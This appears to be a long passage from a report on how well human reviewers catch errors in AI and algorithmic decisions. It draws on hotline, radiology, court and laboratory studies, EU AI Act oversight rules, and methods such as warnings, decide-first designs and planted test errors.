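An overseer with time, energy and skill may notice an error and still let it stand because she would be worse off for overruling the AI. Kremer, de Véricourt and Nikpayam studied this in a laboratory experiment that the press reported on in January 2025. Participants received an AI recommendation and could follow it or make their own decision. Others played managers who paid them bonuses, and the researchers varied how many of the recommendations the managers could see.

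ResponseSource's *Workers are punished for ignoring AI advice* reports that managers paid lower bonuses to people who overruled the AI, even when the human decision was better. Gaskell's *Managers Punish Employees For Not Using Gen AI To Make Decisions* seems to describe the same research and adds that penalties were especially likely when the decision ended badly. The ResponseSource press release doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the penalties, so the result establishes a possible mechanism more than a likely effect at work.

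Even modest penalties could suppress a lot of sensible objections. Suppose a worker loses $10 if she overrules the AI and turns out to be wrong, $2 if she overrules it and turns out to be right, and $3 if she follows it into a mistake. She should overrule it only when:

2 × chance that the AI is wrong + 10 × chance that it is right < 3 × chance that the AI is wrong

That requires her to be more than 91% sure the AI is wrong. If her manager stopped penalising her for being right, she would still need to be 77% sure, because overruling the AI by mistake has worse consequences than following it by mistake. If both mistakes were equally bad and she weren't penalised for being right, 50% would be enough.

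Managers may not intend this. They often can't see what the worker knew, so if she overrules a usually reliable AI and gets a good result, it may look like luck. Gaskell reports that the researchers recommend helping managers evaluate the reasons for a decision as well as its outcome.

Most tests of deference have no manager, so participants can overrule the AI without justifying themselves. For workers whose managers punish them for overruling, these tests probably understate deference. Penalties could also discourage deference, as they might for a doctor whose hospital blames her for every missed cancer but rarely complains about an unnecessary follow-up scan. An experiment could test both cases within an hour by adding a manager and varying which mistakes cost the participant money.

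## Overruling in live use compared with the laboratory

Software can log whether a worker kept an AI's output or replaced it, and the share of outputs replaced is the override rate. This rate will probably be lower where managers punish objections to the AI. It also counts right and wrong outputs together, so it isn't simply the reverse of a laboratory's acceptance rate.

Claude Code's 97% approval rate had the same weakness. If an AI produces 1,000 outputs, 40 of them wrong, and staff overrule 50, they may have caught all 40 errors or only two. The override rate is 5% in both cases, but the share of wrong outputs that staff accepted is 0% in the first and 95% in the second.

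The override rate does limit how many errors staff can have caught. If they overruled only 10 of the 1,000 outputs, they caught at most 10 of the 40 errors. In general:

wrong-advice acceptance rate ≥ 1 − (override rate / share of outputs that are wrong)

If caseworkers at an employment office change one computer-generated profile in 200, and one profile in ten is wrong, they accept at least 95% of the wrong ones. A very low override rate can therefore prove that a safeguard is failing, if the error rate is known. Once people overrule more outputs than are wrong, the override rate no longer sets a minimum for how many wrong outputs they accept, so a high rate can't prove that a safeguard works.

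### Outcomes that nobody sees

To find out which overruled outputs were wrong, an employer has to know what would have happened if staff had followed them. Records usually show only the results of the decision staff made. For example, a bank that turns down a loan applicant doesn't learn whether he would have repaid.

Suppose a program flags 100 calls to a child-protection hotline as urgent. A worker sends investigators to 50 of the families and closes the other 50 cases, and the investigators find a child in danger at every home they visit. The hotline's records would not show whether she was right to close the other cases. The program may have been right about all 100 calls, in which case she closed 50 cases in which a child was in danger, or it may have been right about only the 50 she sent investigators to.

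ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* describes research by Gurkan and de Véricourt, who argue that people who take a machine's advice only some of the time get too few chances to learn how good it is. Workplace Insight's *Even when machines make better decisions than humans, people still override them* adds that systematic overruling need not come from algorithm aversion. Someone who has overruled a better program for years may never have seen the cases that would have changed her mind.

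Researchers can avoid part of the problem when a program malfunctions. If they can later calculate the number it should have displayed, they can tell which outputs were wrong without waiting to see what happened to the people affected.

### Faulty risk scores at a child-welfare hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a statistical tool that displays a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. The tool uses official records, such as a family's earlier contact with child welfare and the courts, to predict whether the authorities will remove a child from the home or someone will report the family again. If the predicted risk of removal is high enough, the screen marks the call as a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the call without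 one.

The county later found that some database queries had returned zero instead of the true value, which made some of the displayed scores too high or too low, though most were right or nearly right. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. They excluded calls on which the law gave workers no choice, leaving 11,802 calls.

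The workers took the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it arrived, probably because the county could not afford more, but they chose different ones. Among calls that a working tool would have marked as mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Workers also followed wrong flags less often, investigating 66% of all the calls that the screen marked as mandatory but 57% of those it marked by mistake. They overruled the other 43% of wrong flags, even though each refusal needed a supervisor's approval.

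An acceptance rate of 57% is not far below the 65% of wrong instructions that Skitka's students followed, but the two figures measure different things. A worker who investigated a wrongly flagged call might have done so anyway because what the caller told her was worrying. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that following the score is therefore not the same as trusting it. Closing a correctly flagged call also isn't always a mistake, since someone may have investigated the family a month earlier.

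Hotline workers did much better when the score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. Social workers who then visited the families offered services to more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that the hotline workers had noticed real signs of risk.

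To do so, they could draw on what they had heard in the call and on the county's records, which showed the history that the tool had counted as zero. They had also made these decisions for years without a score, so they knew how to read a file. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access and experience probably helped, and they ask whether workers hired after the tool arrived would do as well.

The result may make the workers' judgment look somewhat better than it was. The researchers recalculated the scores afterwards, when the information in a case could have changed as officials learned more, for example about who harmed the child. If an investigation added information that raised the recalculated score, the tool would appear to have scored the calls that workers chose to investigate too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues expect such changes to matter less than the database fault.

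Among calls that should have been mandatory, workers investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. This suggests that the score did not influence these decisions, yet workers investigated many more of these calls once they had the tool. Using it may have taught them which kinds of family history to take seriously, or the later updates to the records may explain part of the pattern.

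This is still some of the best evidence for the claim, made by critics of the laboratory tests, that professionals catch errors an online volunteer could not. The workers were making decisions about real children, and they used information that a fully specified task would have left out. But their advantage was large for only one kind of error, and more than half of the wrong flags still led to an investigation.

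### A robot in a maze and a robot in smoke

Experiments on robot guides suggest the opposite. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) simulated an evacuation on a computer. Participants chose whether to let a robot guide them through a virtual maze. An earlier technical report on this kind of task (Robinette and Wagner, 2015) found that trust fell significantly after the robot failed once.

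The group then staged an emergency in a real building. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), each volunteer first saw how the robot behaved on an ordinary task. The researchers then set off fire alarms and filled the air with artificial smoke, and the volunteer chose whether to follow the robot. Geere's *In an emergency, humans are too trusting of robots* reports that all of them followed it, however badly it had performed earlier. The researchers had not expected this, and suggested that the volunteers had come to see the robot as an authority figure.

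Nobody in the building overruled the robot, although they had seen its mistakes and could have simply walked another way. From the virtual experiments alone, one would have predicted that people abandon a robot after one mistake. If smoke and alarms cause this deference, calm laboratory tests understate how much people defer in an emergency.

The comparison is loose, though, because moving from the maze to the building added a physical robot, smoke, noise and a real place to escape from, any of which could have affected how people behaved. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* notes that no earlier study had checked whether people respond to a robot's guidance in virtual reality as they do in the real world. When everyone follows the robot, the result also can't show whether its earlier mistakes reduced their trust. A volunteer who had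 seen the robot fail may have seriously doubted it but followed it anyway because she had no better idea of where to go.

In *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018) tried to explain trust in robots in terms of risk, but they acknowledge that some of their experiments conflict with the theory.

Real competition didn't have the same effect on the players in the quiz tournaments. Gor and colleagues describe a question that began by describing a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat. An AI partner interrupted to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence, but the correct answer was Christ. Its team immediately muted it for the rest of the game. Points were at stake and other people were watching, but the players reacted to one bad failure much as the participants in the virtual maze did. They were also experts who could see that the answer was absurd,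 whereas a volunteer in a smoky corridor couldn't check the robot's directions that way.

### The same radiologists in the clinic and the laboratory

The comparisons so far involve different people in each setting, or no laboratory test. Radiology allows a more controlled comparison, because a radiologist can read the same images twice. In the mammography study by Evans and colleagues, radiologists missed more cancers at work than in the laboratory, so the laboratory test appeared to overestimate their performance.

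An earlier study, *The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008), found the opposite. Nine experienced radiologists reread screening mammograms they had already read in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them. On average, they performed significantly better in the clinic than in the laboratory (P = .035), and they differed less from one another there (P < .01).

Both studies bear on whether laboratory experiments accurately reflect professional judgement, though neither measured deference to AI. If they don't, experiments that add an AI have the same problem. One such experiment, by Agarwal and colleagues, found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. Gur's result gives reason to doubt that the same radiologists would give AI the same weight in live clinical work, but it doesn't show whether they would give it more or less.

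Boone, Halligan and colleagues (2011), in *Systematic review*, searched 11,247 abstracts for research on how the setting affects the reading of medical images, and found 12 usable studies. Only three, including Gur's, compared laboratory readings with readings in normal practice, and all three found better performance in practice. Boone and colleagues suggest that people may take less care when nothing depends on the answer, and that radiologists often do research readings at unsocial hours, after their normal work.

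Another explanation is that doctors had more information in the clinic. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, point out that Gur's radiologists had computer-aided diagnosis in the clinic but not in the laboratory. In another of the three comparisons, by Rutter and Taplin, the clinic readers had ultrasound and magnified images that the laboratory readers lacked. The third, by Meining and colleagues, tested only two doctors, who judged how far cancers had spread. Their laboratory performance improved significantly when they were given the patients' clinical information. An earlier meta-analysis found that such information usually has only a small effect, so it may not explain the whole difference.

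Soh's team tried to remove this problem. They chose 200 mammograms that each of ten expert readers had reported in the previous five years, and asked the readers to judge them again. In two of the three versions of the test, the readers also had the patient's earlier images, as they would in practice. The researchers scored how well the new decisions matched the old ones, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). The score was 0.72 when readers took the test in their own clinic and 0.73 in a laboratory. Without the earlier images it was 0.69.

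For comparison, five other experts read one set twice in the laboratory under identical conditions, and their agreement with themselves was only 0.77. Across the group, moving from real work to a test therefore changed the readers' decisions little more than a repeat reading did, though the match was weaker for some individuals.

Readers also tended to catch more cancers in Soh's tests than they had at work, though the difference was not statistically significant. This may come from how the team chose the images. Where possible, the team gave each reader ten cancers that she had caught in the clinic and ten that she had missed, so her clinic score on the set was 50% by design. If she has a 70% chance of catching each cancer whenever she looks at it, she will catch 14 of the 20 on average in the test, without being any more careful than she was at work.

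Whether doctors do better in the laboratory or the clinic seems to depend on what each setting leaves out. They did better in the clinic when they had extra images or other help there. When Soh's team supplied nearly the same information in both settings, performance hardly differed. In Evans's study, performance was better in the laboratory, perhaps because half of the images there showed cancer, compared with about 1% in the clinic. These results fit the view that no single correction can predict workplace performance from laboratory results.

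Gur found that radiologists differ less in the clinic than in the laboratory, so a hospital that used a laboratory test to choose its most careful reviewers could be choosing them for differences that would mostly disappear at work. Clinics have habits and targets, such as limits on how many women to call back for more tests, that may pull everyone towards the same behaviour. In a later editorial, *Imaging Technology and Practice Assessments*, Gur doubts that researchers can recreate this influence in the laboratory just by telling participants to aim for the same target. He also says other studies should confirm the laboratory effect before people accept it.

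### Judges and recruiters who overrule often

Some records from real work have no matching laboratory experiment. Many American courts give judges a risk score that predicts whether a defendant released before trial will commit another crime or miss a court date. Supporters expected these scores to sharply reduce the number of people in jail. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise research that found a much smaller reduction or none, largely because judges varied widely in how often they followed recommendations based on the scores.

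Albright's 2019 working paper *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* found that Kentucky judges overruled low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which widened a racial gap. Judges in whiter counties also followed the recommendations more often. A judge can overrule a score because she knows details of the case that it leaves out, or because she is prejudiced, and it is hard to tell which from court records. If she keeps a low-risk defendant in jail, for example, he has no chance to show that he would have come back for his trial.

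Another study, in Maryland, is closer to the hotline research because people had made mistakes when calculating the recommended sentences. These recommendations did not come from AI. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, judges were more likely to follow a mistaken recommendation for a violent offence when it was too lenient, and tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh. The Greek teachers also ended up further from the fair grade when the grade they were shown was too lenient. Two cases are too few to establish a general pattern, but they suggest that reviewers may be better at correcting harsh mistakes than lenient ones.

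Recruiters can also overrule a program and hire someone it rated poorly. The trade magazine Carrier Management (2015) reports that, in a study of 15 companies, people hired this way did not stay in the job as long as their colleagues. For six of the companies, the researchers could also check whether recruiters had chosen more productive people, using measures such as calls completed per hour. These hires were no more productive than their peers, and in some cases less so.

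This is evidence against assuming that people who know more than the program will improve on it. Recruiters probably knew things about the applicants that the program did not, such as how they came across in an interview, but that knowledge doesn't seem to have helped. The productivity figures are weaker evidence against the recruiters than they seem, though. If people the program rated poorly did as well as people it rated highly, either the recruiters chose unusually good candidates from the lower group or its ratings didn't predict productivity. It would be fairer to compare the people hired with the applicants the recruiters passed over, but the companies can't observe how those applicants would have performed.

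The judges and recruiters did not defer heavily, so these records support the claim that laboratory tests exaggerate deference. They give much less support to the claim that professionals oversee AI well. In Gaudeul's experiment, recruiters and bankers also did not defer heavily, but they overruled AI partly to suit their own preferences.

The type of question may help explain the difference between settings. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly found automation bias where someone could in principle know the answer now, as with a cockpit gauge or a diagnosis, and algorithm aversion where the answer lies in the future, as with a defendant's behaviour after release. The judges and recruiters fit this pattern. But most of the experiments that found automation bias in Ziadeh and Knoche's survey asked people to predict the future, so the type of question is unlikely to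 be the whole explanation.

### Knowledge of the case and the effort to overrule

Another possibility is that people have no general tendency to defer, and that their behaviour depends on what they know and how hard it is to overrule the system. The cases differ on both:

| Setting | What people knew beyond the output | Effort needed to overrule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, score too low | the call and the family's records | no special approval | investigated almost 60% of calls scored 11–15, compared with about 30% of others in that range |
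| Hotline, wrong flag | the call and the family's records | a supervisor's approval | followed 57% of the wrong flags |
| Virtual maze | the robot had failed | choosing not to use the robot | trust fell |
| Staged evacuation | in some cases, the robot had performed badly | walking another way | everyone followed the robot |
| Hiring | probably an impression of the applicant | choosing someone else | exceptions left sooner and were no more productive |

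The hotline is the best place to compare the two explanations, because the same workers used the same tool throughout. They were much better at correcting scores that were too low than at overruling wrong flags, and only overruling a flag required a supervisor's approval. The effort of getting approval seems to explain the difference.

But another part of the hotline data counts against that explanation. Many scores were too high without triggering a flag, and workers showed little sign of correcting them, even though they could close those calls without asking anyone. They corrected overly high scores most clearly among the highest ones, where they often did need approval. The difference is better explained by what workers knew. A worker could find a family's troubled history in the file if the tool had left it out, but when the tool overstated the risk, she had to notice that the file contained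 less than she would expect from the score, which is probably harder.

The effort of overruling may matter more in other workplaces. The hotline's workers got approval to close about a third of flagged calls, so asking a supervisor can't have been a great obstacle. A clerk who has to write a two-page justification for each objection might give up much sooner.

Signal detection theory helps to separate the two influences. Knowledge of the case makes wrong outputs look more suspicious than right ones, so it raises sensitivity, or d′. The effort of overruling raises the threshold for objecting. By a rough calculation with the simple bell-curve model, the hotline workers' d′ was about 0.75 for scores of 11 to 15 that were too low, but only about 0.3 for wrong flags. For Shaw and Nave's participants, who had only a puzzle and a chatbot, d′ was about 0.6. So the hotline workers were better than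 the laboratory participants at spotting the scores that were too low, but worse at spotting wrong flags.

To show how a reviewer's information and the difficulty of overruling combine, we assume that 5% of an AI's outputs are wrong. A well-informed reviewer has a d′, a measure of how well someone can tell wrong outputs from right ones, of 1.5, and a poorly informed reviewer has a d′ of 0.5. Both object when an output looks more suspicious than the average right output by at least 0.5 standard deviations if overruling is easy, or 1.5 if it is hard.

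| | Wrong outputs accepted | All outputs overruled |
|---|---|---|
| Well informed, easy to overrule | 16% | 34% |
| Poorly informed, easy to overrule | 50% | 32% |
| Well informed, hard to overrule | 50% | 9% |
| Poorly informed, hard to overrule | 84% | 7% |

Nobody in this example has a general tendency to defer, but acceptance of wrong outputs still ranges from 16% to 84%. Differences in knowledge and effort could therefore produce a spread as wide as the one between real settings. Override rates, shown in the last column, are misleading because they fall sharply when overruling gets harder but barely change with what the reviewer knows. They barely change because most outputs are right and her mistaken objections outnumber her correct ones. An office whose override rate dropped from 34% to 9% could not tell from that figure whether its reviewers had become less informed.

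Recruiters who make exceptions freely may resemble the second row. They overrule the program easily, but what they know about an applicant doesn't predict much about his work. Other features of a system could also shift the threshold for overruling it. Brown reports research in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* in which people questioned recommendations more when they could see how a program worked. That would raise the override rate. But people would catch more errors without a matching rise in false alarms only if seeing how the program worked helped them tell which recommendations were wrong.

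The staged evacuation fits this account least well, because overruling the robot took little effort and people who had seen it fail had reason to suspect it. Some may have followed it for lack of a better guide, since they didn't know the route and their d′ for the robot's directions was close to zero. That doesn't explain why none of the volunteers overruled the robot by going back the way they came in, which some of them must have remembered. People may be more inclined to follow whatever seems to be in charge during an emergency.

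A general tendency to defer would raise the threshold for overruling just as effort does, so ordinary records don't show which is responsible. An agency like the one in Allegheny County could find out by requiring a supervisor's approval to close a random half of the flagged calls, letting workers close the other half on their own, and then recalculating the scores to find the wrong flags. If workers overruled many more wrong flags when they didn't need approval, the effort of getting it was holding them back. If they still let most wrong flags stand, they either couldn't recognise the errors or were inclined to defer. Showing some workers the family's missing or corrected records beside the score would help separate these two explanations.

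## What the gap means for human-in-the-loop safeguards

An agency could run this experiment, find that its workers let most wrong flags stand, and still comply with the law. The main European rules on human oversight require that someone be able to review and overrule an AI's outputs, but they don't specify how many wrong outputs that person has to stop.

### What the law assumes about the overseer

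The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many that employers, schools and border authorities use to make decisions about people. The European Commission's current text of *Article 14* requires the companies that provide these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, reject or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

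The act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days before then, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety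 law already covers. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the same dates. The Omnibus also weakened a separate duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now need only take measures to support such learning.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. An employer could try to avoid this rule by having someone click "approve" on every output, so European regulators' guidance requires meaningful review by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts a similar test in statute, treating a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved.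 The European Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation when the AI Omnibus took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

All of these rules assume that a competent person with the power to overrule an AI will do so when the AI is wrong. The AI Act also calls for overseers to be aware of automation bias, but awareness has done little in some experiments. Skitka's students knew that their aid could be wrong and still followed most of its wrong instructions. The recruiters and bankers in Gaudeul's study followed a discriminatory AI as readily as a fair one, despite a warning.

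*Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) criticises the act for focusing on providers and so doing too little about how design and context cause the bias. For example, a provider can describe automation bias in its manual, but the hospital decides how many scans each radiologist reads in an hour. The paper also questions how anyone could enforce a duty to make people aware of a bias.

### Whether weak review is better than none

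Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that oversight requirements can do harm. In his view, people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies create a false sense of security, make flawed systems look acceptable, and let agencies and vendors avoid blame. He proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all, produce evidence that its planned oversight works, and then submit the justification and evidence for public review.

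An imperfect reviewer can still catch some errors. Suppose a program decides 100,000 benefit applications a year and gets 2,000 of them wrong. If reviewers catch 40% of the errors, they protect 800 people from a wrong decision.

Whether those 800 justify the arrangement depends on what would have happened without it. If the agency would have used the program anyway, the reviewers prevented 800 wrong decisions. But if caseworkers used to make only 1,000 wrong decisions a year, and the agency adopted the program because it could promise human review, then applicants are worse off with the current 1,200, even though the reviewers catch errors. Green's argument is strongest in the second case.

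The reply must also account for the correct outputs that reviewers replace with wrong ones. If they do this to 1% of the 98,000 correct outputs, they add 980 wrong decisions, more than the 800 they prevent.

Keeping a person answerable for decisions is valuable even if she catches few errors. A family that loses its benefits can ask a caseworker for her reasons and appeal the decision. But the caseworker deserves blame only if she had the time and information to decide differently. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. This applies to an overseer like the one Mitchell and colleagues describe, whose AI agent writes faster than she can read. The manager who set her workload should answer for at least some of the errors she misses.

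### What a regulator should do with a laboratory result

Suppose a regulator will allow the benefits program only if no more than 1,000 of its 2,000 errors get past the reviewers. The provider has tested reviewers in a laboratory, and the regulator has to decide what to make of the result. The three views of laboratory tests give different advice:

| Wrong outputs accepted in the laboratory | If real oversight is worse | If real oversight is better | If no single rate carries over |
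|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (600 errors get through) | not enough to approve | approve | test at the agency |
| 60% (1,200 errors get through) | reject | not enough to reject | test at the agency |

A regulator who treats the laboratory rate of deference as a minimum for real work can reject a system because the rate is high, but can't approve one because the rate is low. A regulator who thinks the tests exaggerate deference can approve a system with a low rate, but can't reject one with a high rate. Each can skip a test at the agency for one of the two results.

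Laboratory tests can overstate or understate how well people perform at work. In Evans's study, radiologists missed more cancers at work than in the laboratory, but in Gur's they did better at work. The evidence therefore favours testing human review in the workplace, at least where an organisation relies on it to prevent serious harm.

A small clinic may not be able to afford such a test. The regulator could ask the provider to test its system at the first few clinics that buy it, and accept those results for clinics with similar staff and workloads. If nobody can run a test and the harm would be irreversible, it is more cautious to treat the laboratory rate as a minimum. This may exclude some safe systems, but it avoids approving a dangerous one because volunteers did well in an hour-long laboratory test.

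### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

An organisation that finds its reviewers accept too many errors can try warning them, which is the cheapest remedy and the closest to what the AI Act requires.

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested them in three experiments with a simulated AI. Participants looked at pictures of tissue made up of dark and light cells and decided whether a patient had a fictitious disease, which depended on which colour was more common. The AI was wrong on 10 of 60 pictures, always ones with the same close mixture of colours. In the first experiment, 175 students read either that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or neither. The other two experiments, with 198 and 243 online participants, used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. These are the shares of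 the ten pictures that people got wrong:

| | No warning | Warning | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 29% | 13% ("20% wrong"), 20% ("80% correct") | not tested |
| Experiment 2 | 30% | 17% | not tested |
| Experiment 3 | 35% | 32% | 4% |

There were only two possible answers, so anyone who got a picture wrong that the AI had also got wrong had given the same answer as the AI. Warnings clearly reduced acceptance of these wrong answers in the second experiment. In the first, the "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the unwarned group only in the second half of the time with the AI, and the "80% correct" group did not differ significantly from either group. In the third, the warning made no significant difference while the AI was on. Experiments 2 and 3 used almost the same warning, which reduced acceptance by about eight percentage points on a rough average of their results.

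Ignorance of the AI's faults doesn't explain why people followed it. In the third experiment, more than 80% of participants who had the AI's help said afterwards that they had detected errors, whether or not they had read the warning. On average, they estimated that the AI was wrong about 20% of the time, close to the true 17%. Most of them would have met the AI Act's standard of awareness, yet as a group they accepted about a third of the AI's wrong recommendations.

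Vicente and Matute also had participants classify more pictures after the AI was switched off. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI without a warning misclassified 24% of the critical pictures. People who had been warned misclassified 15%, and people who never had the AI misclassified 6%. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning protected people from picking up the AI's bias, because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the group without AI. But this conclusion is tentative, because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly.

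These participants read one warning and then worked for about 15 minutes. An employee who sees the same warning every morning for a year may stop reading it. An accurate warning about a good system could even increase deference, because someone told that 1% of recommendations are wrong has reason to trust the rest.

### Making people decide first

Employers can also change when the AI's answer appears. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) is one of the main sources for the claim that deciding before seeing the AI's answer reduces over-reliance. In the study, 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals and were asked to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a similar-tasting one that had few. A simulated AI suggested swaps and gave reasons. It was right on 75% of the meals, and on the rest it overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates.

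Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others used one of three slower designs, in which they decided first, clicked a button to ask for the suggestion, or waited 30 seconds for it. When the AI was wrong, the results were:

| | Suggestion shown immediately | Slower designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose to replace the AI's wrong ingredient | 64% | 48% | – |
| Chose the right ingredient to replace | 8% | 27% | 49% |
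| Followed the AI's whole suggestion | 30% | 26% | – |

The difference in the last row could be due to chance. The slower designs helped people notice which ingredient the AI had overlooked, but people using them still did much worse than those who had no AI.

Over all the meals, people chose the right ingredient about as often with the slower designs (57%) as with the immediate suggestion (56%). By a rough calculation, when the AI was right, they chose correctly about 67% of the time with the slower designs and 72% with the immediate one. Part of the slower designs' benefit may therefore have come from people rejecting the AI more often in general. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three slower designs, so their experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than making people wait.

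*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite effect. In the study, 298 people recruited online predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out, after seeing the student's grades, family background and debts. A simulated AI predicted 11 of the 15 outcomes correctly. About half of the participants made their own prediction before seeing the AI's, and they accepted significantly more of its wrong predictions than those who saw it at the start. Their odds of accepting a wrong prediction were about 58% higher, which would raise a 50% chance to about 61%.

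Those who decided first spent longer on the task, about 16 minutes instead of 14, so the result was not just due to people being too lazy to think. Spillner and colleagues suggest that having already thought about a case made people more open to the AI's view. However, every participant saw wrong predictions about the same four students, so the result may depend partly on those students.

The two tasks differ in what a person can do after disagreeing with the AI. Someone who picked the potatoes can look at the plate again and see that the AI missed them. Someone who expected a student to graduate has no way to check, and may take the AI's disagreement as evidence that their own prediction was wrong. This could also explain why, in the heart-sound study, deciding first did not help physicians who thought the AI was 96% accurate. If so, deciding first should work best where people who disagree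 with the AI can recheck evidence that settles the matter. This explanation is a guess from a few experiments, none of which followed people through months of ordinary work.

### Training and second reviewers

Training people to do the task well may not be enough for them to catch the AI's errors. Vicente and Matute's participants all had to pass a practice round. Those who then worked without AI got 4% of the critical pictures wrong, while those who saw wrong AI recommendations got about a third of them wrong.

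Training people about automation bias has partly worked. In another experiment with simulated flights, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that such training led people to follow fewer wrong instructions but did not help them notice events that the automation failed to announce. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which prompts at the moment of a decision improved diagnoses more than teaching doctors about bias beforehand. In some experiments that Vicente and Matute review, people who saw an AI fail early on followed it less, but seeing early failures can also make people reject good advice.

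A second reviewer sounds like a stronger safeguard. Suppose each reviewer misses 40% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 16%. But they probably find the same errors hard. If half of the errors are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer misses 20% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones, both will miss 20% of all errors:

0.5 × 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.20

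If the second reviewer trusts the first, the pair still misses 40%, and the employer pays for a second review that adds no protection. This is why it matters that the AI Act requires two people to verify a biometric match separately. In the flight experiment, two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to follow wrong instructions and to miss events that the automation had not announced. The crews worked together, so the experiment doesn't show how well two separate reviews would do.

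Gaube and colleagues propose another way to divide oversight. One person reviews individual outputs, another looks for changes in the system's performance over days or weeks, and a compliance officer checks that the organisation meets its legal duties. Someone tracking overall performance could have caught the failing heart-sound program. But this division doesn't make the person reviewing individual outputs better at catching errors, so an employer still needs to know how many that person catches.

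### Planting known errors

Airport security measures how well screeners detect threats during their normal work. Software inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into the X-ray images of real bags, a method called threat image projection. The screener doesn't know which images contain a false threat until she responds, and the software records whether she found it. An employer could test reviewers of AI outputs in the same way, by mixing known errors into their normal work. Evans and colleagues used this approach with mammograms.

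The number of errors needed depends on how precise the answer has to be. For a 95% confidence interval:

errors needed = 1.96² × catch rate × (1 − catch rate) / margin²

If the catch rate is near 50%, an employer that wants to estimate it to within 10 percentage points needs about 96 errors (3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01). About 62 are enough if the rate is near 80%. Halving the margin to five points quadruples either number.

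If 1% of outputs are wrong, an employer would need about 9,600 ordinary outputs to get 96 errors, and someone would have to work out the right answer to each output. If the employer plants the errors, it needs only 96 outputs and already knows the right answers.

Planting errors saves a great deal of checking, but not necessarily much time. If the employer plants only one error per 100 outputs to keep errors rare, it needs about 9,600 outputs to plant 96. A reviewer who handles 100 outputs a day will need 96 working days, and a team of ten about two weeks. With an error planted in one of every ten outputs, a single reviewer would need only about ten days, but she would probably catch more errors than she usually does because they would no longer be rare.

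The 96 errors are also enough to estimate only the team's overall catch rate. To estimate separate rates for easy and hard errors, or for two different reviewers, the employer needs about 96 errors of each kind or for each reviewer. If the ten reviewers are a sample of a much larger staff, 96 is too few because reviewers differ. With a moderate correlation of 0.1 between results from the same reviewer, the employer would need about 180 errors spread over about 19 reviewers. If the 180 errors were split among the same ten reviewers, the estimate would be only as precise as one from about 67 unrelated errors.

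The employer should also record how often reviewers reject correct outputs, because a reviewer who knows her manager is counting missed errors may start to reject everything that looks slightly odd.

### Keeping the test safe and secret

A planted error must never take effect. If a reviewer approves a planted refusal of benefits, the software has to stop the refusal letter before it reaches the family. Evans's team used old mammograms whose outcomes doctors already knew, so no patient was waiting for those results. Where an output takes effect immediately, as with a robot or an agent that runs commands, the employer may have to run the test in a simulation, which has some of the same problems as a laboratory test.

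Reviewing planted cases also takes time away from real ones. If one case in 100 is planted, reviewers lose little time, but an overloaded emergency department might reasonably refuse to give up even that much. Planted cases made from old files can also expose private information unless the employer removes names and other identifying details.

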